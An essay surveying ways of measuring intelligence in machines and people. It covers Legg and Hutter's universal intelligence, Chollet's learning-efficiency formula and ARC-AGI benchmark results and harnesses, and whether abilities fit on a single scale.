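The environments are also unlike the ones in which people and animals live. Legg and Veness examined randomly generated examples and found the shortest ones dull, while many with programs about 30 symbols long seemed incomprehensible. The measure includes complex worlds full of other agents, but gives each a minute weight. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposes giving complex environments more influence. Hibbard later suggested testing agents on a series of increasingly difficult sets of environments and ranking them by the hardest set they can pass.

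Goertzel's proposal goes furthest, since it weights goals and environments by how much they matter for the kind of system under study. This makes the score more realistic but no longer universal. A version weighted for human life would be human-referenced, and one weighted for deep-sea robots would rank systems differently.

Some critics doubt that the real universe is computable. Legg and Hutter reply that no known law of physics prevents a computer from simulating a process as accurately as one likes, given enough time. Quantum computers solve some problems faster, but they cannot solve any that an ordinary computer could never solve. This objection is therefore much less serious than the one about the reference machine, which arises even if every environment is computable.

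### From the definition to a test

The earliest test based on these ideas came before the measure itself. In 1998, Hernández-Orallo and a colleague published the C-test, a set of series whose difficulty is rated without human scores, using Kt as the measure of complexity. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it interleaves a, z, y, x, which runs backwards through the alphabet, with a, c, e, which skips every other letter. The designers kept only series with one explanation much simpler than its rivals, which makes the answer depend less on the reference machine.

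In the C-test, subjects only have to spot patterns. Legg and Hutter object that an agent needs to be more than an "insightful spectator" to succeed in the world. It also has to explore, plan and cope with the consequences of its actions.

Legg and Veness built an interactive test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They chose BF as the reference machine, a minimal programming language with eight commands in which valid random programs are easy to generate. Each random program becomes an environment. Long programs are less likely to be generated than short ones, so sampling gives simple environments more weight without anyone having to calculate their complexity. This saves a lot of computation, since finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running over 2 trillion programs.

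As a practical compromise, the researchers discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps in a round, because they might never stop. They also ran each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

After 100,000 rounds per environment, the agents ranked as expected. From worst to best, they were a random agent, one that picks whichever action has had the highest average reward, several versions of a standard learning program called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a workable approximation of AIXI. In shorter runs, MC-AIXI no longer came first because it learns slowly, but the others stayed in the same order. So the length of a test can change a ranking even when the environments and the reference machine stay the same.

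The order also stayed the same after small changes to the reference machine, such as using 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5. This is some evidence that the choice of machine may matter less than feared. But these are all variants of one machine, and Legg and Veness say that others need testing. AIQ's zero is also a convention. Leike and Hutter describe a natural choice of weights that gives the random agent a score of 1/2, so whether one agent counts as twice as intelligent as another depends on where the scale starts.

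Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that would also work for people, animals and future machines. Their "anytime" test is meant to suit subjects of any ability and speed. An examiner should be able to stop it at any moment and have a rough score, which becomes more precise the longer the test runs. The test starts with very simple environments and makes them more complex and faster when the subject does well. The score depends on how far the subject gets, instead of being an average over all environments.

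They also exclude environments that are no use for comparing subjects. A random agent's average reward must be zero, and no sequence of actions may trap the subject in a "heaven" or "hell", where the rewards are always good or always bad. Leike and Hutter later used such traps to manipulate the rankings. The restriction on traps also excludes some real situations, since people do make irreversible mistakes.

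### Twenty people and a simple learning program

*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) used a simplified version of this test to put people and a machine on the same scale. The subject moves between cells linked by a few possible actions. Two characters, Good and Evil, also move between the cells, each repeating a fixed pattern. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits, and Evil leaves negative ones. The subject does not know which character is which, and has to work out the patterns to collect positive rewards and avoid negative ones.

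The researchers tested 20 people, all doctoral students or staff at a university department, in seven environments with three to nine cells. Each person made 350 moves in total. The screen used neutral symbols, with no skull and crossbones for Evil, so that people could not use their knowledge of the world. The researchers also ran Q-learning on the same exercises.

Rewards ranged from −1 to 1. The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, and the difference was not statistically significant. This does not prove that they were equally good, because the reported statistics suggest the people's true average could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.05 above Q-learning's to about 0.09 below it. The test did work in one respect, since both did worse when the patterns of Good and Evil were more complex.

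The experiment favoured Q-learning in some ways and people in others. Q-learning used the best of 400 combinations of settings tried on environments of this type, while the people were new to the task. But the people received written instructions and could apply what they learned in one exercise to the next, whereas the program started afresh each time.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was probably not general enough, because they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) argue that the prototype may well be a universal test, since it can examine anyone, but that it does not measure intelligence properly. The reasons they suggest include that the patterns were too simple, the environments were too similar, and social behaviour was absent.

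Rejecting the test because humans did not win is fair, because the researchers have other evidence that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. People learn languages, build houses and play games they have never seen before, and this particular program can do none of that. The test used only seven small worlds of the same type, and a test that narrow can produce a tie between a general agent and a specialised one.

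This argument justifies rejecting the prototype, but it would not justify rejecting the full measure if that also produced a tie. The full measure gives most of its weight to simple, abstract environments, and Legg and Hutter say it is hard to know how well a person would do in the more complex ones. If a very thorough test still placed people level with a simple program, researchers would have to accept the result or change the weights until people came out ahead. Changing the weights would make the score human-referenced, and the case for doing so would rest on a judgement that houses, languages and unfamiliar games matter more than abstract patterns.

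### How universal a test can be

The hope for a single test for all kinds of subject led to a research programme. *Universal psychometrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda, 2014) describes it as measuring abilities in the "machine kingdom". Dowe and Hernández-Orallo explain that its basic idea is to keep the task the same and adapt the interface, meaning how the subject perceives the task and responds. Examiners should first derive the task from a mathematical definition of the ability, then work out how to present it to a person, a parrot or a program.

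Cases from medicine show that how able a person appears can depend on the interface, even when their abilities stay the same. Doctors assumed that Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome, was in a vegetative state until somebody realised that she could spell out words by blinking. Scott Routley, who had also been diagnosed as vegetative, could answer yes-or-no questions through mental images that a brain scanner detected.

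A fair interface should neither add information about the task nor hide any. One way to ensure this is to translate the task one-to-one, so that each situation in one version corresponds to exactly one in the other. But as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge, translating can itself take computation. Two versions with the same information can therefore differ in difficulty. For example, a person can find a cat in a photograph at a glance but could spend hours finding it in the list of numbers that encodes the photograph. A program that reads only numbers would have trouble with the photograph instead.

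Dowe and Hernández-Orallo propose that a more universal test should use many configurations of interface, speed and resolution, and take the subject's best result. If an animal scores 20, 35 and 60 with three interfaces, its score is 60. This deals with many of the auxiliary factors that make a single failure ambiguous, but it requires adapting the test to each subject. Adapting it is harder when examiners do not know what the subject finds rewarding, and harder still when they cannot tell whether a subject is present.

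The best result so far is only a lower bound, because another interface might raise it. The bound is probably close to the truth for people, since teachers and examiners have spent centuries finding ways to present problems to them. Examiners have tried far fewer ways with octopuses. Even with identical tasks, a comparison between the two will favour humans until researchers have put comparable effort into finding the best interface for the octopus.

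## Learning efficiency and the case for a human reference point

An agent's universal intelligence depends on what it achieves, not how it gained the ability. An agent that works out a game in ten minutes could therefore get the same score as one whose programmers typed in the rules. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) bases a rival measure on the difference between those two agents. Chollet also argues openly for judging general intelligence against humans, which Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid.

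### How to buy skill

Chollet argues that developers can improve a system's skill at a task without making it more intelligent. One way is to give it built-in knowledge, which he calls priors. If an engineer studies a type of IQ question and writes a program that answers it, the only intelligence involved is the engineer's.

A program can also become skilled through large amounts of training data. For example, it could store every situation it has met in a video game together with the best move, then respond to each new situation with the move stored for the most similar one. Because a game can supply unlimited practice, the store can grow large enough for the program to play well without understanding anything about the game. Chollet thought the learning systems of 2019 worked much like this. OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of play at the team game Dota 2 and beat top players, but it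 played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

People can easily confuse skill with intelligence because high skill does reveal intelligence in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can learn many other things. This inference depends on how people acquire skills, so it does not apply to a machine that acquired its skill some other way. Chollet therefore defines intelligence by how little built-in knowledge and experience a learner needs to gain a new skill, provided that the task is worth doing and somewhat unpredictable.

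### The formula

Chollet separates the learner from what it produces. In training, the learner meets situations from a task, gets feedback, and writes a program for the task. The finished program then faces new situations without the learner's help. Skill is a property of the program, and intelligence is a property of the learner. In simplified form, a learner's intelligence is

average over the tasks in a scope of: ω × θ × p × G / (P + E)

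A scope is the set of tasks under consideration. The value that the examiner places on a task is ω, the level of skill that counts as solving it is θ, and *p* is the probability that training produces a program at that level. The other three terms use Kolmogorov complexity. Take the shortest program that solves the task at the required level, and call it the solution:

- *P*, for priors, is the share of the solution that the learner has before training. Knowledge with no bearing on the task adds almost nothing to *P*.
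- *E*, for experience, adds up the relevant information that each step of training offers and that the learner does not yet have, again as a share of the solution. Repetition costs nothing once the learner has absorbed the point, but a slow learner pays for it every time.
- *G*, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that is still missing from the learner's initial state and the shortest program that would have been perfect in training.

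Suppose that the solution is 1,000 bits long and that ω, θ and *p* are all 1. Two learners start with 200 bits of it. The first learns the remaining 800 bits the first time it sees them. The second learns only a third of what each step offers, so it must be shown 2,400 bits. There are also two programs. One contains the whole solution from the start, and the other is the program that stores past moves, trained on so many situations that nothing in the test is new to it.

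| | P | E | G | G / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Solution built in | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Store of past moves | 0 | 1 or more | 0 | 0 |

All four end up with the same skill. The last two score zero because nothing in the test differs from what they already had, so the formula does not count skill that somebody supplied in advance.

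*G* is the oddest term, because it makes the simplest explanation a poor guide. A program needs extra length to handle unexpected cases. Chollet gives the example of a program that learns to label points on a line. The point −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true, so one of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero". That rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15.

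The formula fits badly with the puzzles Chollet designed to go with his definition. A puzzle setter usually wants the simplest rule that fits the examples to be the answer. But if that rule also solves the test, *G* is zero by definition, and the solver gets no credit for finding it. The formula could still work if the shortest rule often fit the examples only by accident, but the setter of a well-made puzzle tries to prevent that. This looks like a fault in how the formula measures surprise. It doesn't undermine the simpler idea that learning from less is a sign of intelligence, and Chollet does not present the formula as the one true definition.

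Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate universal intelligence, and the lengths again depend on a reference machine. The choice of machine matters less here because the lengths appear in ratios, not in an exponent. If changing the machine alters lengths by up to 100 bits, a ratio based on a 1,000-bit solution can change by roughly a tenth, while one based on a million-bit solution hardly changes. Puzzles that people can solve in a minute probably have short solutions, though, so the choice of machine would matter most for them.

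### The argument for a human frame

A measure of this kind needs a scope, and Chollet argues that the scope has to be human. He calls this "anthropocentric", meaning that it takes humans as its reference point, not that it is biased. He reasons that generality is always relative to a scope, that the scope of all possible tasks is uninformative, and that human-relevant tasks are the only scope researchers can now assess.

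He supports the claim about generality by comparing intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so a battery of sports tests would produce a general factor much like Spearman's. Human bodies can also do things that evolution never prepared them for, such as climbing Everest. But the human body is not general in an absolute sense, since it could not survive on Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms. They pack shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three, and not at all in four.

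These examples describe people working in their heads. With paper, a person can multiply ten-digit numbers, and mathematicians handle four dimensions through algebra. In principle, a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any procedure that a computer can. Chollet answers in a footnote that outside resources, such as pooling many people, make human thinking only incrementally more general. He is right in practice, because time and paper run out. Two systems can still be compared without naming a scope if one can learn everything the other can and more. That is seldom true of systems as different as people, dogs and programs, so the premise that comparisons need a scope mostly holds.

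The premise that the scope of all tasks is uninformative rests on the "no free lunch" theorems, under which all agents perform equally well on average when every problem counts equally. Even if we reject that scope, the human one is not the only alternative. Chollet notes that the tasks relevant to our universe are not an even sample of all conceivable ones. A test could use tasks that face almost any animal that moves about, such as finding the way home or keeping track of prey that has gone behind a rock. People would still write the list, as a defender of the human frame could reply, but the tasks on it need not be specific to people.

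The weakest premise is that researchers can assess only human-relevant tasks. Researchers have run informative tests on pigeons and elephants, though it took them years to learn how. People can also easily check answers to some tasks that are far beyond their ability. Finding the two factors of a 600-digit number may be hopeless, but a laptop can confirm them instantly by multiplying them.

Chollet's further reason for a human reference point is that judgements about which tasks matter are subjective. He writes that people would take no interest in a system whose abilities had no overlap with their own, and might not even see it as intelligent. That may be true, but he also complains that people overlook the intelligence in an octopus's camouflage because it does not resemble anything they do. Limiting the measure to abilities that interest people would repeat that mistake.

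Chollet concludes that a human frame "is not only legitimate, it is necessary". The claim of legitimacy is well supported. A measure has to state its scope, and anyone who wants to build a machine that can learn what people learn should choose the human one. But his own formula counts against the claim of necessity, because it lets the examiner choose the scope and the values ω, and a marine biologist could choose them to suit octopuses. He also qualifies the claim with the words "at this time", so it describes the state of the field in 2019 more than the nature of intelligence.

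### Puzzles that assume only what infants know

Chollet holds that a fair comparison between a machine and a person requires that both can learn the same tasks, start with similar priors, and are tested against the same level of skill, which the examiner fixes. Whichever needs less experience to reach that level is more intelligent. He takes the priors from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what humans know from birth. It lists four kinds of knowledge: that the world consists of lasting objects, that some of these are agents with goals, that small quantities can be counted and compared, and that space has directions, distances, insides and outsides. He adds that humans share most of this knowledge with other primates. He argues that a fair test should avoid everything people learn later, including words, arrows and the idea of a cat.

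His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, follows these rules. Each puzzle has about three examples, each showing a grid of coloured cells before and after some change. The person or program has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid, for instance by completing a symmetrical pattern, and has three attempts to get every cell right. Of the 1,000 puzzles, Chollet kept 200 private so that developers could not prepare for them.

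The puzzles remained hard for AI systems for about five years. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a 2020 contest winner reached about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models went from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024 despite an enormous increase in training data, which was good evidence that more data alone did little to improve performance on the puzzles. Then OpenAI's model o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces. Chollet said o3 showed a kind of adaptation to new tasks that earlier models of the family had never shown. The extra computing raised the score by 12 points, but his formula has no term for computation, which he had listed in 2019 with time, energy and risk as further kinds of efficiency that could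 be added.

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with puzzles that take a person about 300 seconds instead of 30. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's contest, which limits computing, reached 24% at a cost of $0.20 a puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation came to suspect that the largest models were succeeding partly through practice. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, have a program check its solutions, train the model on the correct ones, and repeat this millions of times. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which correctly matched numbers to the colours that ARC puzzles use, although the Foundation's prompt had not mentioned ARC or the colours.

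Any system trained this way has gained skill on the benchmark through practice, which Chollet designed the benchmark to prevent. The colour code proves that the model had seen ARC material, but not how much of its score came from that. Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't prevent such practice when a developer can create similar ones.

### From puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-3 is an interactive test that counts a player's moves, a measure close to Chollet's idea of experience. The fewer moves a player needs in an unfamiliar game, the less it has had to see before understanding the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how the designers tried to hold priors constant by banning numbers, letters, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also tested whether two games were different by looking for a single program that solved both and was at least 50% shorter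 than the two separate solutions joined together. If there was one, the games were probably too similar.

Strictly, the comparison with people still breaks Chollet's 2019 rule that a system with more extensive priors than humans should not take such a test. A language model has been trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. The defence is that only knowledge relevant to the task counts as a prior, and neither people nor models have much relevant knowledge of a truly new game. This defence depends entirely on the games being new. The human players also had prior knowledge, since they were adults at a testing centre in San Francisco and many of them had probably played video games before.

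The format of ARC-AGI-3, however, favours people. They see a picture in which objects stand out at once, while a model receives the same 64 × 64 grid as text and has to find the objects among 4,096 values. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* states that humans and machines received identical information, but that information is harder to use as text, which makes a machine's success more impressive.

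### Two baselines and a cap

An ARC-AGI-3 score is the square of the ratio of human to machine moves, so a machine that needs 100 moves against a human baseline of 10 scores 1%. The baseline was originally the second-best of about ten first-time players, so very few people could score 100%. ARC Prize changed it to the median of the players who completed the level, giving luck as the reason. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and the wrong choice could put the lowest number of moves out of reach. One lucky run therefore set a baseline that good reasoning could not match. The median is much less sensitive to such a run.

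The cap changed at the same time, from 100% to 115% for each level. Under the old cap, a player who beat the baseline easily on five levels and slipped on the sixth could not make up for the slip. Suppose a game has six levels with weights from 1 to 6 and a baseline of 100 moves on each, and a player takes 90 moves on the first five levels and 125 on the last:

- With a cap of 100%, the last level scores 64%, and the game scores (15 × 1 + 6 × 0.64) / 21 = 89.7%.
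- With a cap of 115%, the game scores (15 × 1.15 + 6 × 0.64) / 21 = 100.4%.

So a perfect average no longer requires matching the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize still explains a score of 100% that way.

The Foundation reported that the two changes together added only about half a percentage point to scores. This is unsurprising because machines scored so low at the time, and doubling a score of 0.5% adds only half a point. The same change could lift a system that finishes most levels from 40% to 80%. The revision was reasonable, but its effect was bound to grow as machines improved.

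Neither baseline describes a typical member of the public, because both come from players who finished the games. People made 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and 145 of them (42%) succeeded, according to the Foundation's table. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another.

### Parity, with the right harness

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize ran the model at several settings of reasoning effort, meaning how much it thinks before it moves:

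| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its memory intact, the model scored almost as well without extended reasoning as with the maximum. When its memory was not intact, its best score was still 34 points below its worst score with intact memory. The harness affected scores far more than the amount of reasoning did.

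In the run at maximum effort with the provider's features, the model used on average 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline. This advantage does not depend much on the change of baseline from the second-best player to the median player, since the older baseline would reverse it only if the second-best players had needed less than about half as many moves as the median ones.

Since September other models have caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* table, which runs to late November, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The Foundation announced its annual contest results on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score under the standard harness, with 81.2% against 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, though GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.2 under a different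 harness.

Contestants' systems have to run offline, on much less computing power. The team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.6%, more than twice the 30.2% that ARC Prize lists for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the highest-scoring commercial model of July. On ARC-AGI-2, four teams passed the 85% threshold for the Foundation's grand prize, and the researcher Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%. Chen's team finished 1.4 points behind Tufa Labs on ARC-AGI-3, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

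### What a score without the harness would mean

The two harnesses' different scores started a dispute about which one should count as the model's. When OpenAI published its higher figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, it argued, in effect, that a model should keep its earlier reasoning during the test if it was trained and sold to work that way. According to The Decoder, the Foundation answered that one standard approach without provider-specific settings kept comparisons fair. The Foundation also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

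The provider's memory features are the fairer condition for comparing a machine with a person, because the people who took the test could remember their thoughts from one move to the next and did not have to work from a few notes. A shared interface makes more sense for comparing two companies' models with each other, because it removes differences in the quality of the companies' memory software. However, it also favours models that are good at writing notes to themselves, a skill they may not need anywhere else.

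With either harness, the score always measures the model and the harness together. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next unless some software feeds it back, so without a harness it could not play a game of several hundred moves. The standard harness gives the model a sparse memory, while the provider's harness gives it a rich one.

Once software counts as part of the system, some of the system's skill can come from that software. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the models unchanged and wrote a harness that requires a model to write down a game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 95.4% with the new one. The second score is somewhat inflated, because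 the researchers reran every game that scored below 80 at a higher setting and kept the better result. But reruns alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

This case resembles Chollet's example of an engineer who solves an IQ question and writes the answer into a program, since people devised the physicist's method and the model only followed it. It is harder to separate people's contribution from the model's in the case of GPT-6 Astra, which wrote its own tools when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find paths, then added one for combat and one to predict the patrols.

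The 2019 formula suggests a way to divide the credit between a system and its harness. Its term for priors, *P*, covers everything the system starts with, including the harness. A harness that contains the rules of a game would push *P* towards 1 and the score towards zero. One that contains only general advice, such as testing a guess before relying on it, holds very little of any particular solution and would barely lower the score. The tools that Astra wrote during a game would count as Astra's own work. This matches Chollet's position in July, when he accepted general-purpose settings and ruled out knowledge of the benchmark. Nobody can calculate *P* in practice, so the best available check is to run the harness on games that its designers have never seen.

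### After parity

The score gives little further information about the leading models, because it caps the credit for beating the human baseline. The gap between Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7% and GPT-6.2's 100% comes from levels where Claude Fable 5.2 did badly, and neither figure measures how far a model is ahead of people on the other levels. The cap comes from the Foundation's scoring. Chollet's formula has no cap, and he saw no reason to treat human efficiency as an upper bound.

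The raw number of moves holds more information, but it also has a limit, because every level has a shortest solution. If that takes 20 moves, the median person takes 50 and a machine takes 24, then no later machine can use over a sixth fewer moves than that machine. Counting moves has also separated the players less than ARC Prize expected. It had predicted that machines would finish games but waste moves, and found instead that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays within the human range. If so, the number of moves adds little to the list of finished levels.

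The Foundation accepts that its tests will become obsolete, because it designs them to measure the remaining gap between machines and people. Faisal reports that it is working on ARC-AGI-4, which will include tasks that call for new ideas and which it hopes to release in early 2027. A human baseline will be harder to establish for these tasks. The Foundation has so far kept only games that at least two of about ten ordinary people could finish, and few ordinary people produce an original idea in a 90-minute session. It could restrict the test to inventions that most people can manage, or it could compare machines with experts, but then the human baseline would represent a much narrower group of people.

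## Whether intelligence can be put on one scale

Anyone who compares machines first with ordinary people and then with experts assumes that all three can be placed on one line. In the popular version, the line runs from insects through mice and apes to humans, and machines start at the bottom and move up. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this the linear model of intelligence and find it in the work of Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In this model, narrow programs such as Deep Blue come first, then a machine with roughly human general intelligence, then one far more intelligent than humans.

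Intelligence can be put on one scale only if any two systems can be compared and the comparisons are consistent, so that if apes outrank mice and mice outrank bees, apes also outrank bees. Even a ranking by body weight meets these conditions. It is harder to find an order that reflects intelligence and doesn't change when somebody measures it in a different but equally reasonable way. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) summarises a talk in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed five common fallacies about AI, including the assumption that a chess computer's intelligence is on a continuum with a person's.

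### Better at everything, or better on balance

One system dominates another if it is at least as good at every ability and better at one or more. It then ranks higher whatever positive weights an examiner gives the abilities. The mathematician I. J. Good had something like this in mind in 1965 when he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. An examiner could rank such a machine above people without deciding how much music counts relative to mathematics. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is similar but asks for superiority in virtually all "domains of interest", without specifying whose interest counts.

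Dominance becomes rarer as the number of abilities grows. If a coin toss decided which of two systems was better at each ability, one would dominate the other a quarter of the time with three abilities, but only once in 512 times with ten. Real abilities are not independent in this way, and the more strongly they correlate, the more often one system dominates another. If they all rose and fell together, a single scale would describe every system perfectly. Whether one scale works therefore depends partly on how strongly abilities correlate.

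Even animals popularly ranked far below humans in intelligence can do some things better than humans. Pothos and Widdows mention pigeons that found their way home over more than 100 km, which few people could do without a map or directions. They would not call an individual pigeon intelligent for this, because homing is a standard skill of the species, as walking is for people. That is a reason to leave homing out of a measure of intelligence, but it would also exclude human vision, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel regard as a huge part of human cognition.

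Where neither system dominates, the weights decide. Suppose two systems have these scores out of 100:

| | Recalling facts | Handling unfamiliar objects | Planning | Total with weights 50/20/30 | Total with weights 20/50/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 30 | 60 | 71.5 | 52 |
| System B | 50 | 85 | 65 | 61.5 | 72 |

If planning keeps its 30%, A leads whenever facts count for more than 40%, and B leads whenever they count for less.

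Human-like weights can be chosen in several ways, which may rank A and B differently. Weighting abilities by the hours people spend using them would probably favour B, since people dress, cook and move things about throughout the day. Weighting them by what employers pay for them could favour A. Weighting them by how well they reflect *g* would favour whichever ability best predicts the others among people. Choosing between these weights requires a judgement about what matters, and the meaning of "intelligence" doesn't determine which judgement is right.

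### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on an argument by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes "savant systems" that far exceed people at some things and fall well short at others. Schneider counts current chatbots among them. To behave just like a normal adult, they would have to improve in some respects and be "dumbed down" in others. A machine could therefore become superintelligent without ever having been humanlike, so people who wait for a humanlike machine as a warning may never see one.

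A defender of the linear model can accept all this and still argue that a machine might reach human level overall with an odd mixture of strengths, just as a hiker must pass the three-quarter mark to reach the summit, whatever the route. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that there is no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark, because there is no principled way to weight different goals and environments.

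They propose the terms "familiar" and "strange" intelligence instead. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles ours in what it does or how it does it. A dog's is more familiar than an octopus's. An AI system's is stranger still, because it has a quite different architecture and, unlike an octopus, doesn't need to find food or a mate. The terms openly use humans as the reference point, but they describe likeness to people, not rank.

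Tests designed for familiar kinds of mind can give misleading results for unfamiliar ones. Researchers found that changes to a photograph too slight for people to notice could make an image-recognition program put it in the wrong category. Critics concluded that such programs had never learned the categories. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed experimentally that the programs were responding consistently to features that were present in the images but that people could not see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions, which people don't treat as proof that humans lack general intelligence. The comparison is fair as far as intelligence goes, but the errors could still be dangerous in a self-driving car.

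Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one bizarre failure does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that one success, such as on an IQ test, does not show that it has broad abilities. How much we can infer from one result depends on how closely abilities correlate in the population the system comes from. If two abilities correlate at 0.7, people who are two standard deviations above average at one are, on average, 1.4 above average at the other. If the correlation is 0.1, they are only 0.2 above. Nobody knows the correlations for a machine unlike any before it, so their caution seems right there. It is too strong for a new language model that resembles hundreds of earlier ones, because researchers have measured how those models' scores correlate.

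### The evidence for a single scale

The best argument for one scale is that Spearman's pattern has held up for a century. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports that a single component typically explains 40 to 60% of the variation in people's test scores. He also cites a finding that *g* factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, so quite different sets of tests rank people in nearly the same order.

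Scores on AI benchmarks, the standard tests for models, are also correlated. The research organisation Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, finds an average correlation of 0.79 among 12 benchmarks, with every pair positively correlated.

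Correlations this high limit the damage that arbitrary weights can do. If every pair of tests correlates at *r*, then two indices, each the average of *n* different tests, correlate at

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With *r* at 0.79 and the 12 benchmarks split into two sets of six, the average scores on the two sets would have a correlation of about 0.96. Two rivals who each used a different set would rank the models almost identically. So the claim that for any Model X there is an equally plausible Model Y with a very different result looks wrong for this group of models and this kind of test. It could still hold for two leading models whose scores are close, or for abilities that the benchmarks leave out.

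The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this agreement. Its method, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe, gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units above the difficulty should score 88%, and one two units below should score 12%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible total. The method can still compare models that never took the same test, because other models took more than one test and so link them.

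Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully describe a model's abilities, but they use one for simplicity. Their fit underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on a software-repair benchmark and overestimated that of several Claude models on a benchmark that uses images. The index also weights benchmarks in hidden ways. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty roughly doubles its influence without changing any questions. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its field. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience, so the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary.

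### What the common factor in AI models consists of

Several teams have extracted a common factor from AI scores, and it explains more of the variation than the common factor in human scores does. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, attribute about 66% of the variation to it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and Zhu's first component explains 79% among 96 model configurations.

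Much of this is because newer models are better at nearly everything. Zhu finds that release date accounts for about half the variation in the leading factor. When Krakauer removes the time trend from his set of 19 models, the first component's share of the variation falls from 90% to 77%. Zhu's equivalent adjustment lowers the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few models the true change could be anything from a small rise to a fall of 33 points. A large factor remains in both cases. Zhu adds that removing the effect of date also removes real progress, so the smaller figures cannot simply be treated as correct.

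Krakauer says a group of AI models also differs from a sample of people because developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, train them on overlapping text, and know which benchmarks people will judge them by. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its 75% figure as a sign that many benchmarks test the same thing. According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac think "achievement" is a better word than "intelligence" for what the models have, since the tests mostly reflect acquired knowledge.

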